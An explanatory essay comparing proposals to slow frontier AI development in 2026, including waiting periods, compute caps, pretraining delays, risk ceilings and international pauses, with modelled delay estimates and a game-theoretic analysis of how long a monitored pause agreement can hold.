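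These steps are weaker than Anthropic's earlier pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Which part of the loop each tool slows

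| Tool | What it slows | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of new models as researchers | Research with the previous model |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments, and the number of AI researchers | The search for better algorithms, within the cap |
| Delayed training run | Arrival of the next large model | Experiments, and improvement of existing models |
| Approval tied to safety evidence | Training, internal use or release, until the evidence is good enough | Work that needs no approval |
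| Full pause | All capability research | Safety research and, usually, chip production |

How strict a waiting period is depends on what it blocks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the wait is over. They could keep training it in the meantime. If the rule blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would save up better algorithms to use all at once.

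The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60 days only when a company releases the model to the public. According to AdamYedidia (2026) in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Patel considers AI research a riskier use of a model than public access, so he thinks a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for research. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would let companies use only released models for research. Either rule would make it harder for the leading company to hide how far ahead it is.

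### Why a wait can add more time than it lasts

During a waiting period, a company keeps doing research with its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company gets as much done as it would have in 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. The next model then arrives 12 days late, and the company has to wait again before using it. After six generations the company is 72 days behind, more than the length of a single wait.

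The losses also grow as progress speeds up, because a model of a given age is further behind the latest one. On Gan's 18-month path from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, using a model two months older would slow research by 9% at month 6 and by 60% at month 18. With a two-month lag throughout, the path takes about 2.6 months longer.

Gan's path would take only a limited amount of time longer even if a rule permanently kept the AI that does research, the compute for research, or both at their starting level. The table shows how long the path takes in each case.

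| What stays at its starting level | Time from Automated Coder to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months |
| The AI that does research | 30 months |
| Research compute | 32 months |
| Both | 81 months |

Holding back only the AI adds 12 months, and holding back only the chips adds almost 14. Holding back both adds more than five years, because then neither can make up for the other.

### The estimates side by side

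| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |

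Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. His figures for the 60–90-day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so it is not an independent check.

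Most of the added time would come before human-level AI. If the lower end of Lifland's range for TED-AI corresponds to the 60-day wait, that wait delays TED-AI by about 106 days and superintelligence by 126, so the time between the two would grow by only about three weeks. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may use different settings.

The six-week training delay adds so little because research continues in the meantime. If software improves sixfold a year, the January run can use methods about 23% more efficient than the November run would have had. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. But a commenter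 on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

Four extra months could be enough time for rivals to install chips they had already ordered or for a legislature to finish an emergency law, but it would not be enough to build a chip plant. If the rule covered only some developers, the rest would gain on them.

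### Critics who want more

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not add the year or two he hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only safe response is to stop, and that a 14-day wait barely slows development. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

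Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He also thinks a cap on research compute is more promising than blocking models until their safety catches up. His first choice is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, far longer than the American lead.

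Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his belief in safe development more than he argues for it. Much of the disagreement over how long to delay depends on how hard alignment is, and we can't determine that from any of these delay estimates.

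### What keeps growing during a pause

A single pause can delay AI by less time than it lasts. Chip factories and data centre builders keep working during the pause, so developers restart with more compute than they had when they stopped. In Gan's model, a pause at the Automated Coder milestone has these effects.

| Length of pause | Delay to TED-AI | Time from restart to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 months |
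| 12 months | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

A later pause adds more time because less of the path to TED-AI remains for catching up. A 12-month pause that starts at month 12 delays TED-AI by 9.3 months. If chip production also stopped, any pause would add its full length.

A three-year pause gives governments and safety researchers three years to prepare, but progress afterward is five times as fast as it would have been without the pause. This is the "overhang" that many people worry about. Rivals that used the pause to build chip plants would also restart in a stronger position, so a pause in research can prolong the contest over compute or even change who is ahead.

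### How long an agreement to pause can hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies a pause by two countries that don't trust each other. If one country is six months behind and secretly resumes research, the leader has to notice and respond before the other catches up. The leader's time to respond shrinks during the pause because the lagging country's stock of chips keeps growing.

Good monitoring can deter cheating. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1 and successful cheating 3.2. A country that gets caught in time ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating stops paying when

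1·p + 3.2·(1 − p) = 2.5, so p ≈ 0.32.

As the response time shrinks, keeping the chance of detection at 32% takes more monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from racing, so it won't accept a monitoring burden greater than that.

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
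| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which neither country would choose to renew the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If both countries promised to do the same amount of safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and the agreement could last until month 25.5. If compute grew faster, doubling every three months, the agreement could last only until month 10.9.

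Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The response time shrinks only because the follower's compute grows, whatever the payoffs are. A plan from the AI Futures Project has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than the time to any of Gan's dates. An agreement that also stopped compute growth would keep the response time from shrinking.

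### Tying progress to safety evidence

Some rules let development continue only while the risk stays below a set limit. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors limit each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that nobody can know in advance how much time such a rule would add, because nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces risk. In the paper's example, a similar limit delays development by up to 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. The delay grows to 25 months if it is half as productive, and to 52 months if a quarter as productive.

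Without any safety research, the final model in this example would carry about 57 times the risk the limit allows, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take about 17 months. If the leader can delay by a year before a rival catches up, it has 30 months to reach TED-AI. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the halvings take longer than that, and the leader can't meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

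The developer can meet both by spending the first year entirely on safety research. Compute quadruples during that year, so the developer can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% in Gan's main full-speed case. The extra chips that make a later breakout faster can therefore also make development safer, though customers would get no service for 30 months.

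Rules that fix how a developer uses its compute or models add a predictable delay but an unpredictable amount of risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute adds 12 months, as does allowing research only with models from 21 months earlier. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute limit would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the model restriction would raise it by about 17, because the developer would spend more time running dangerous models.

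The best rule also depends on whether a foreign rival keeps racing. Without a racing rival, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% in Gan's model, and a lag on research models lowers it to 68%. With one, the same rules raise the worldwide chance from 80% to 97% and 87%, respectively, because they slow the leader mostly near the end, which lets the rival draw close when AI is most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start, with the leader's research compute moved to safety, lowers the worldwide chance to 29%. That figure assumes the danger ends once the first country reaches TED-AI. If the rival's development remains dangerous until it also reaches TED-AI, the chance is 94% even with the pause.
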